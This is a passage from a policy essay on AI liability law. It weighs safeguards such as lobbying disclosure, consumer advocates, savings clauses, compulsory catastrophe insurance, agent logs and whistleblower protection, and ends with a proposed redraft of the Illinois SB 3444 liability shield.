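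*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats the two directives as signs of an emerging consensus that ordinary liability rules suit AI badly. The withdrawal suggests that the consensus is stronger among scholars than among governments. There was a reasonable case for dropping the proposal, because the product directive already covers the most serious injuries and companies would have had to learn a second set of rules for the rest.

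In the United States, a House draft of October 2026 aimed to make it easier to sue developers. A new right to sue would add little for the hospital's patients, who can already sue for negligence. They would benefit much more from an early right to see the agent's log, or from a presumption against a developer that had failed to keep one.

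## Safeguards in the lawmaking process and in the statute

When a committee rewords a definition or Congress overrides a state law, a person injured years later may have no claim. Legislatures can make this less likely by changing how they write laws and by including certain clauses in them. Companies can get around each of these safeguards to some extent, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

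### Disclosing who wrote the text

If nobody knows who drafted a bill, nobody can ask the drafter why it includes a phrase such as "reasonable certainty." A disclosure rule would require sponsors to publish the text that outsiders gave them and name whoever paid for the drafting.

The European Union requires some disclosure of lobbying. Its commissioners meet only lobbyists who have joined a public register, which lists their clients and spending. Members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists. Since 2023, the member leading work on a bill has also had to attach a list, known as a legislative footprint, of the organisations that contributed to it. The list does not show which organisation contributed which wording, and the member decides which organisations to include.

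In 2013, the campaigners behind the website LobbyPlag compared amendments to the EU's draft data protection law with companies' position papers. They found that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from Amazon and eBay, among others. This is evidence that disclosure can expose copying, but not that it leads to better laws.

A company could avoid the rule by suggesting wording over the telephone or working through a trade association. The rule should therefore cover amendments as well as bills, and require the client to be named along with the lobbyist. It still would not cover conversations that neither side recorded.

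### Expert staff for legislators

Legislators would depend less on free drafting if they had their own technical staff. Several experts Wei and colleagues interviewed wanted government to build more expertise. A technical expert on staff in Colorado could have warned legislators about the loophole in the phrase "reasonable certainty".

Congress once had such a staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical subjects for its committees under a board of members from both parties. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described it as widely praised for impartial advice. The office closed on 30 September 1995 after more than 20 years. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* explains that Republicans had just won the House after 40 years in the minority and wanted to show voters that they would cut waste.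 The office's budget was under $25 million a year. Even doubled for inflation, that is well below the $80.8 million that Leading the Future raised.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took over part of the work of the closed Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and then opened a dedicated unit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* reports that outside evaluators liked the first assessment, on biometrics at the border, but expected difficulty running "two necessarily different cultures" inside one agency. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) proposes a modern successor to OTA.

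All this is evidence of reputation and output. Showing that a study changed a vote or improved the resulting law is much harder. An expert office is also easy to weaken, since opponents can cut its budget and companies can hire away its best people. Without a right to see developers' test results, it would still have to rely on what developers chose to tell it. States have written nearly all the AI laws discussed so far, so an office in Washington would have helped little with them.

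### Publicly funded advocates

Expert staff advise legislators, but they do not argue for the people a weak safety rule will injure. Electricity customers also lacked advocates in the 1970s, when each had only a small stake in a utility's profits. Since then, 33 American states have created public offices to argue for them.

A state commission sets a monopoly utility's prices and the return its shareholders may earn. A consumer advocate has a right to see everything the utility files, can call witnesses, and can appeal to a court. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes a 2006 case in which Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for a return of 11 per cent. The advocate's expert used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045 per cent, slightly below the 10.19 per cent its own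 staff had recommended.

Fremeth and colleagues studied 1,349 price reviews between 1980 and 2007 and found that commissions allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower in states with an advocate than in states without one. The difference came to $7.9 million a year for the average utility, or 3.7 per cent of its operating income. The typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and cost $1 million to $2 million a year. Utilities in states with an advocate also asked for fewer reviews.

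States that created advocates may already have been friendlier to consumers. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that state politics predicted the creation of an advocate better than rising fuel costs did. Fremeth and colleagues tried to remove this bias by following states over time and using a statistical method designed to isolate the advocate's effect. Their result is among the best evidence for any safeguard in the lawmaking process, but it measures who got the money, not whether everyone was better off. Some of the households' gain came from business customers, and too low a return can discourage a utility from maintaining its network.

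An AI advocate could read unredacted incident reports and challenge weak rules for auditors. It would probably achieve more before an agency than before a legislature, because legislators can ignore a good argument without giving a reason. A utility commission, for example, must base its decision on the evidence or risk having a court overturn it.

Companies can respond by finding allies. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2016) argues that firms invest more in building support as opposition in regulatory hearings grows. A developer could pay for a friendly users' group, or ask legislators to settle the question in a statute before the advocate can be heard.

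### Moving between government and industry

An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it leniently, and a former official can sell introductions to old colleagues. US federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company in a specific matter they handled personally. It also bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave.

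There is good evidence that contacts are worth money. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients had evidently been paying for access. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them.

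These rules are easy to get round, because a former official can usually advise a company's lobbyists without contacting the agency. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries for examples of stronger safeguards, including binding rules on conflicts of interest. But long bans would seriously hurt government recruitment in AI. Most people who understand frontier models work for frontier developers, and few would join a government evaluation team if they could not go back. A short ban that covers behind-the-scenes advice on matters the official handled would deter fewer recruits.

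### Federal floors and savings clauses

Federal floors and savings clauses protect stricter state rules and injury claims only if Congress words them carefully, as the law on drugs and medical devices shows. The Supreme Court ruled that a patient injured by a burst balloon catheter could not sue, because the statute on devices barred state requirements. A year later, it upheld an award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The Food and Drug Administration had approved both the catheter and the drug's label, but Congress had never barred such claims over drugs.

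A company can try to get around a savings clause by arguing that an injury claim obstructs a federal purpose, as Honda did in the airbag case. Congress could prevent this by stating that compliance with the federal law is no defence and instructing courts not to infer preemption from the law's purposes. It should also leave developers free to do more than the federal minimum. In 2011 the Court barred claims against makers of generic drugs because federal law required them to copy the original label, so they could not add the warning that state law required.

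### Protection only for verified care

SB 3444 offered immunity in return for documents that nobody had to check. A safe harbour could instead depend on an independent finding that the developer's precautions were reasonable. For the finding to be independent, someone other than the developer would have to choose and pay the assessor, as in the Gujarat trial.

A developer could still pass the assessment in January and give its agent new tools in March. Any protection should therefore lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, until an assessor reviews them again. Even a good assessor will sometimes approve a careless company, so the finding should affect how a court weighs the evidence but not cancel the victim's claim.

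### When insurance reduces risk

None of these clauses helps a victim who wins a claim against a company with no money. Compulsory insurance would, but it might not reduce accidents. A company whose insurer will pay has less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

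Insurers can make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, refuse cover to those who neglect basic precautions, or charge careful customers less. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover at 8 per cent, or $40 million a year, and the insurer offers 6 per cent if the developer's agents must ask before running commands on anyone else's server. The discount would save the developer $10 million a year, so it would install the $2 million safeguard from the hospital case. If the insurer charged 8 per cent either way, it would price the risk but give the developer no reason to reduce it.

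Some insurers do this work thoroughly. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums based on the results. Car insurers tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before NHTSA did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout also cites an American study of drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer.

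The pollution studies that Trout reviews had more mixed results. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution had little benefit and sometimes seemed to make companies more careless. Insurance against rare, large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appeared to reduce harm. One likely reason is that insurers concentrate on their largest policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

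Insurers can also reduce their own losses without preventing harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and that insurers covering employment claims mainly coached employers in how to avoid lawsuits. An AI insurer might likewise advise a developer to keep its risk reports vague. That advice would save the insurer more money under negligence, where a claim can fail for lack of a document, than under strict liability, where the claimant need not prove carelessness.

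Negligence liability creates another problem if one insurer covers a whole industry. Courts often judge care by what the industry normally does, so an insurer that pays for better safety research may raise the standard its own customers must meet. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best alongside clear and strict liability. Insurance would have done very little under SB 3444, because an insurer has no reason to prevent careless accidents that nobody has to pay for.

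### What insurers now exclude

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI accidents because they did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and reports that it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table follows the descriptions in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

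| Form | Physical injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Not affected | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Excluded from cover for products and completed work | Not affected |

CG 40 47 broadly excludes insurance coverage for harm "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content, including text, images and code. If a physiotherapy clinic used a chatbot to write an exercise plan and the plan injured a patient, the patient might win in court but find that the clinic's insurer would not pay. A small clinic might not be able to pay either.

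Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI, because they rely on most of their customers not having the same accident at once and have few past AI claims from which to estimate the danger. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line. A human inspector might have missed one defective item, but the camera could pass thousands before anyone noticed.

It is not yet clear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that their use would become visible only as policies came up for renewal. By October, brokers were urging businesses to check their cover (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). Many policies still do not mention AI, and this silence could lead to disputed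 claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). But silence may be better for victims than a clear exclusion, because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have a financial interest in arranging cover, but the warning is plausible because AI contributes to so much ordinary work.

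Disasters were largely uninsured even before these forms appeared. Trout says it is "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A blackout caused by an AI agent would probably fall under the infrastructure exclusion.

### Designing compulsory cover

These exclusions affect how a legislature should write an insurance requirement. Trout warns against requiring every AI business to buy perhaps $100 million of cover while letting insurers keep their usual exclusions. Insurers would compete for customers and adjust their prices only after claims arrived. That may be tolerable for small, frequent accidents, but insurers should not wait for a few catastrophes to happen before working out how to price the risk of them.

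Trout would instead require only frontier developers to carry insurance, with coverage of about $2 billion or more, for named catastrophes that the insurer could not exclude. A large company could get around this by buying the policy from its own insurance subsidiary, called a captive. If it paid the captive $160 million a year, the money would stay within the group and no outsider would have a reason to inspect the company. Trout would therefore bar captives from satisfying the requirement and accept only insurers with high financial-strength ratings.

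A simpler rule would let a developer show that it had enough money to pay claims. Proof of funds protects victims up to the required amount, but, like a captive insurer, it brings in no outsider to inspect the developer. It would be a sensible fallback if nobody would sell the insurance.

Congress could easily require more insurance than anyone would sell, which would ban frontier AI by accident. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

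Trout suggests two ways around the shortage. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or the government could make insurers cover the risk together. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses, and engineers on loan from developers would understand the models better than any outside insurer. But if five developers owned a mutual, all five would have an interest in keeping incidents quiet, so a public regulator should be able to read its inspection reports.

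The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout agrees that this will be hard but replies that even a crude premium, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage the company from expanding too fast. Insurers can also require particular precautions, as cyber insurers did when they made customers use more than a password to log in.

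Insurers have priced some catastrophes well once they knew what to look for. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion without disrupting the market. But they did badly with risks they had hardly considered, such as terrorism before the attacks of September 2001 and business closures in the Covid-19 pandemic. A misaligned system could cause a kind of harm that nobody had anticipated, so compulsory insurance is a poor substitute for safety rules. Trout's employer could also profit from wider demand for AI insurance, which is a reason to test the proposal on a small scale first.

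### Logs and the burden of proof

Insurance pays only after someone proves a claim, and the patients in the hospital case could not prove theirs without the agent's records. A statute could require developers to keep a log of each agent's instructions and actions for three years, and to give it to an injured person early in a case. If the log were missing, the court would presume that the agent had caused the harm and that reasonable care would have prevented it, unless the developer proved otherwise.

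This would change American law considerably. A federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side. A developer that automatically deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone threatens to sue, avoids that assumption. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The revised EU product directive includes a presumption against companies that withhold evidence, but it is too new for anyone to know how well it works for AI.

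Developers could comply with a logging requirement in unhelpful ways, such as recording commands without the instructions that led to them or handing over millions of lines that nobody could search. The statute should therefore list what a log must contain. Logs also hold users' private conversations, so a court should limit who may read them and for what purpose.

### Protecting employees who speak up

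A log records what an agent did, but an employee may know what managers thought about it, as Harley Copp did at Ford.

Rewards seem to matter as well as protection. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where an informant can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Most of the whistleblowers whose names became public lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

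The state frontier laws protect employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report concerns. Contractors and engineers outside the safety team may have to rely on more general laws. Companies can also use contracts to discourage people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A good whistleblower clause would cover contractors, cancel any agreement that prevents a report to the government, and pay for useful information. It would also attract some mistaken and malicious reports, which an agency would need staff to sort.

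### Expiry dates with a required review

Legislators who write a law for a new technology will get some of it wrong, and a company that benefits from a mistake will defend it. An expiry date makes legislators vote again if they want to keep the law. A required review gives them evidence for that vote, such as how many people made claims, how many received money and how much compliance cost.

The Price-Anderson Act shows the benefit and the weakness of putting an expiry date on a liability cap. Congress used one renewal to replace taxpayers' money with an industry pool, but it extended the cap on liability for nuclear accidents every time, so a temporary favour became a lasting one. An AI developer with a similar cap would only have to win a routine renewal to keep it.

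The expiry date should apply to provisions that favour developers, such as a liability shield or a ban on state laws, and not to safety duties. If a safety duty had an expiry date, developers could end it by persuading legislators to do nothing. An expiring shield makes planning harder for developers, so a term of about five years seems more reasonable than one or two.

### What the safeguards cost

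Expert studies and public reviews take time, and delay usually helps developers in a state with no AI statute. Legislatures should publish drafts and expert advice alongside a bill without giving anyone the power to hold up the vote.

Disclosure rules also affect the constitutional right to petition the government. In 1954 the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could require paid lobbyists to disclose who was paying them and how much. A rule that treated Cynthia Montoya like a lobbyist, because she suggested a sentence to her senator after her daughter's death, would be much harder to justify. The duty to disclose should fall on paid advocates and on the sponsor, and it should not force a charity to name its ordinary members.

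Badly designed safeguards could hurt small firms most. A premium of $120 million would close nearly any start-up, and even detailed logs could be expensive for a company like Aidgentic, which builds chatbots on other firms' models. Compulsory catastrophe cover should therefore apply only to frontier developers, and Trout suggests that if smaller developers must also insure, the required cover could rise with their activity. But a small firm's victims are injured just as badly, so savings clauses and the ordinary duty of care should apply whatever the company's size.

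### Redrafting the Illinois shield

Section 10 of SB 3444, in the Illinois General Assembly's text, provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it published two documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A legislator could keep the reward for safety work and drop the immunity for carelessness with wording like this:

> (a) A developer that causes a critical harm by failing to take reasonable care is liable for that harm. Nothing in this Act limits any other claim under state law.
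>
> (b) If, when the harm occurred, (1) the developer had published its safety protocol and transparency report and was following the protocol, and (2) an independent assessor chosen by the Attorney General had found the developer's precautions reasonable within the past year and since the last material change to the model, the claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.
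>
> (c) In every other case, the developer must prove that it took reasonable care.
>
> (d) If the developer cannot produce the model's activity log, the court shall presume that the model caused the harm and that reasonable care would have prevented it, unless the developer proves otherwise.
>
> (e) Subsection (b) expires after five years unless the General Assembly renews it following a public review of claims, payments and compliance costs.

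A developer that qualifies under (b) now gets an easier defence. Suppose its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of critical harm. Claimants would win 70 per cent of the time if the developer had to prove it had taken care, and 40 per cent if they had to prove it had not. Qualifying would cut the developer's expected payments from $7 million a year to $4 million, so it would spend up to $3 million a year to qualify. Compulsory insurance should therefore go in a separate section. If it were a condition of (b), a developer facing a $40 million premium would give up the easier defence.

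Under the redraft, a developer could also no longer qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, since neither shows that the developer was careful. It would have to follow its protocol both before and after releasing the model.

Developers might object to (c) because ordinary negligence law puts the burden of proof on the claimant. But the developer holds the evidence and can move the burden back by accepting an independent assessment. Developers would have a stronger objection if the state had too few assessors, so (c) should not take effect until enough are available.

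Under the redraft, a careless developer would have to compensate the 100 families in the blackout case, even if it had published its documents and had not been reckless. If the developer had been careful, the families would probably recover nothing from it and would need something like the vaccine compensation fund.
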